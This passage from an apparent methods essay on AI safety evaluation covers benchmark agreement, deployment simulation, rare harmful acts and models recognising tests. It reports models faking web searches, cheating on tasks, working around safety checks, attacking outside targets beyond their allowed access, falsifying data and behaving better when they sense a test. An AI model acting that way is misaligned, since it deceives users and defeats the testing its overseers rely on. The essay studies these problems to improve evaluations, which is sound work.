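Without labels, an evaluator can at least check whether different benchmarks agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models separately for each type of harm. If two benchmarks both measure privacy, their privacy rankings should agree more closely with each other than with the same benchmark's rankings for unrelated harms. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so the choice of benchmark mattered more than the type of harm. Only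 four of the ten types passed this check, all narrowly. The check is rough because it matched types by name, and benchmarks may use "privacy" for different things. Benchmarks that agree could also share an error.

Checking whether the test prompts resemble what users ask requires deployment data, even if every label is perfect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such data before a launch. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. After the launch, it compares this predicted rate with the rate in real use.

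When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. Among the kinds that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

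The same LLM judges scored the replies before and after each launch. A judge that misses some kind of deception will miss it both times, so the forecast will look accurate. Evaluators therefore need human labels to check the judge and deployment data to check the prompts.

This objection limits what evaluators can conclude from sensitivity analysis. They have good reason to distrust a result that changes with an irrelevant detail, but they still need outside evidence that a result is right even if nothing changes it.

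### When the average is the wrong output

A test for a dangerous ability is meant to measure the most a model can do. If a model can plan a cyberattack with one scaffold but fails with nine others, the average of the ten results greatly understates the danger. The one success shows that the model has the ability, so treating it as noise defeats the purpose of the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a configuration like this when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Astra had to solve difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The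 average of about 6% describes neither case. Someone who deploys Astra needs to know that leaving out one instruction makes such attacks about 30 times as common.

The output to analyse depends on the question.

| Question | Output to analyse |
|---|---|
| Does the model have a dangerous ability? | The best score in any configuration, measured again on new items |
| Can a determined attacker succeed? | The chance of at least one success in n attempts |
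| How often will a rare harmful act occur? | The probability of an act at least this severe, for a stated population of prompts |
| Does the model meet a safety limit? | Whether each configuration crosses the limit, and which ones do |

The highest of many scores is partly luck, so it needs a second measurement. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure the best each model could do at telling tests from real conversations. For each model, they tried all 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions from a list of 20. They chose the best set using a fifth of the transcripts and, for four models, checked that the choice also worked on transcripts they had not used. The best questions differed between models, so using the same set for every model would have underestimated some of them.

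An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if half of the harmful requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 1%, and 100 attempts per request succeed on only 43% of requests. The evaluator therefore needs a success rate for each request. OpenAI reports its jailbreak tests (attempts to get past a model's safety training) in this form, and counts a success for the model only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

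### Rare harmful acts

Rare acts often don't appear in a test. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At 0.01%, a test with 1,000 runs would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. If 1,000 runs produce no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the usual 95% limit of about 3 divided by the number of runs. Averaging the runs doesn't help, because the average will almost always be zero, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

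Variance-based indices work especially badly here. Suppose an agent leaks a file only when ten conditions coincide, and each condition is independently present in half of the runs. The leak rate p is 1/1,024. It rises to 1/512 when a given condition is present and falls to 0 when that condition is absent. The variance of these two rates is (1/1,024)², and the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). The condition's first-order index is the ratio of the first variance to the second, which is 1/1,023, or about 0.1%, even though removing the condition would prevent every leak.

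The total-order index of each condition is about 50%, which is much more informative, but estimating it takes a huge number of runs. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) calculated both indices for an engineering test function that fails about 1.4% of the time. With 600,000 points, the total-order indices were stable, but some of the small first-order ones were very imprecise. An engineer can evaluate a formula that many times, but an evaluator who pays $1 per agent run can't afford the $600,000 it would cost.

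Collecting harmful runs and looking for what they have in common takes much less computation. In the example, each condition is present in half of all runs but in every leak. With only ten leaks, an irrelevant condition would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being present in all of them. Similarly, if a third of all runs use a certain scaffold but two thirds of the harmful runs do, the harmful rate with that scaffold is twice the overall average and four times the rate without it. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) shows how to calculate first-order indices from such a collection with almost no extra computation. The comparison is misleading if the search for harmful runs favoured some configurations, because those would be overrepresented among the failures.

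In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for extreme behaviour and estimate its probability. They draw prompts at random from a defined population and keep the fraction that produces the most extreme responses. They then generate variations on those prompts, accept only those whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts at each of three steps, and 40% of the final set crosses the threshold for extreme behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. They got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

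Eshra and colleagues studied very long and very repetitive responses, which are easy to grade by degree. Their method would be harder to use for an act like leaking a password, which may have no partial version to guide the search. They defined the population of prompts using another language model's vocabulary, and the probabilities varied a lot with the population, so they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

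*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 queries. This is useful for planning, but it assumes that the real queries come from the same population as the test queries.

Evaluators should use sensitivity analysis differently when they need to find worst cases and rare events. They can still vary many factors together, but they should choose an output that matches the danger. For rare harmful acts, the objection does hold against the usual variance indices, and evaluators should leave those indices out.

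### When a perturbation reveals the test

Rewording a scenario may make it look more or less like a test. If the model then behaves differently, the evaluator may have measured its reaction to being tested instead of its sensitivity to wording.

Models recognise tests quite well. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's series of closed models, the newest scored highest. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether its own transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues,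 such as exam-style questions.

Recognition does not have to affect behaviour, but sometimes it seems to.

| Statement added to the prompt | Models | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheats on the task | 34% | 7% |
| This is a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheats on the task | 57% | 53% |
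| A grader will assess the response | 35 open models | Complies with a harmful request | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 35 open models | Complies with a harmful request | 18.0% | 12.2% |

The Claude results come from a blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes a few days' work on a single environment. The results suggest that a perturbation that is harmless for one model can ruin the test for its successor.

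*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models that a grader was watching made them more careful, but so did telling them that the situation was real. A drop in harmful behaviour after a test-like statement therefore doesn't prove that recognising the test caused it. The paper also compared several measures of recognition, behaviour and control across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to changes in how a request was framed, a strong correlation of −0.79. The other measures were only weakly related, so no single score for test recognition reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

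Researchers have also tried to suppress test recognition inside the model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by Ivanov, describes inhibiting an internal pattern associated with tests. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random changes had much smaller effects. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that the patterns for recognising tests and for refusing requests overlap, so suppressing one may directly weaken the other. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and probably differs between models.

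Companies don't always report how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had recognised a test and let this influence a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

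Evaluators can respond by measuring recognition in every configuration. After a run, they can give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test, as Williams and colleagues did. The recognition rate is then a second output of the sensitivity analysis. If a new wording changes the rate of harmful behavior but not the recognition rate, the wording itself is the more likely cause. If both change, the evaluator can't separate the two explanations without further experiments.

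The recognition rate also depends on implementation choices. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, differences between the models that wrote them accounted for 11% of the variance in how test-like real conversations seemed. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing the system prompt's instructions about how the target should think eliminated recognition, even in capable models. An evaluator might easily have considered those instructions irrelevant.

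If a model recognises the test in nearly every configuration, more perturbations won't show that it is safe. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

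Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise, but models can still recognise them. When OpenAI used its own staff's coding tasks to simulate Astra's deployment, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

This objection doesn't affect changes to the judge or parser, because the target model has already responded and never sees them. It seriously limits what we can conclude from changes the target does see, because a stable rate in recognisable tests is evidence of how the model behaves in tests, but not necessarily elsewhere.

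### Who chooses the levels?

An evaluator can make almost any result look robust by testing only similar options. For example, if Zhang had used only the third version of each type of judge prompt, the harmful rates for DeepSeek V3 would have ranged from 33.3% to 37.5%, instead of 13.3% to 37.5%, and Zhang could have reported that wording hardly matters. A "robust" verdict under the audit card for social simulations also covers only the changes someone decided to test.

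Anthropic ran into this problem with its tests for blackmail and other extreme behaviour. It left the full results out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested, and the tests were "many similar variants of three core scenarios" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic therefore expected that the model also recognised the tests when it did not say so. Adding more variants of the same scenarios would have made the result look more precise without making it more trustworthy.

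Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, is only a partial remedy, because an evaluator could secretly try many configurations on an already released model and then register only the convenient ones. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the configurations and then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards.

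They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model had to say which peer reviews were written by AI, although all the reviews dated from 2020 and were presumably written by humans. In the other, it had to say which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and neither day should have been chosen more than half the time. In about 73% of cases, a configuration that produced a false finding with one model did not produce one with the next. In a preregistered trial, six of the seven configurations that had produced false findings with the previous model did not produce them with the new one.

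A safety evaluator usually wants to know about a particular model and can't wait for the next one. Registering the configurations before getting access to that model gives some of the same protection. This works better for outsiders than for the developer, who can try the configurations on unfinished versions. The registered plan should include the prompts, sampling settings, parsing rules and how unreadable replies will be handled, as in the template by Thomas and colleagues. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that researchers should disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned.

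Someone with no stake in the result should choose the levels, because preregistration doesn't widen a narrow set of configurations. The tests of Astra show how much this can matter. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target that it was not supposed to attack, and Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute also used difficult hacking problems, but in a scenario of its own design, and recorded the 60 attacks in 499 runs. The two tests differ in many ways, and Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, so the 12% attack rate is not a forecast for real use. Still, someone who varied only the wording of OpenAI's test could easily have missed the behaviour.

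Outside evaluators can also draw configurations at random from a large pool and use the results to bound the share of the pool in which the model would fail. If the model passes in all k configurations drawn, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The limit is 14% with 20 configurations and 5% with 59. This assumes that the evaluator can reliably tell whether the model passes in each configuration, and it doesn't apply to configurations outside the pool.

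Because evaluators are free to choose the levels, outsiders should choose the configurations when developers want others to accept that a result is robust. The outsiders should register their choices before they get access to the model. Developers can still run their own analyses to find weaknesses.
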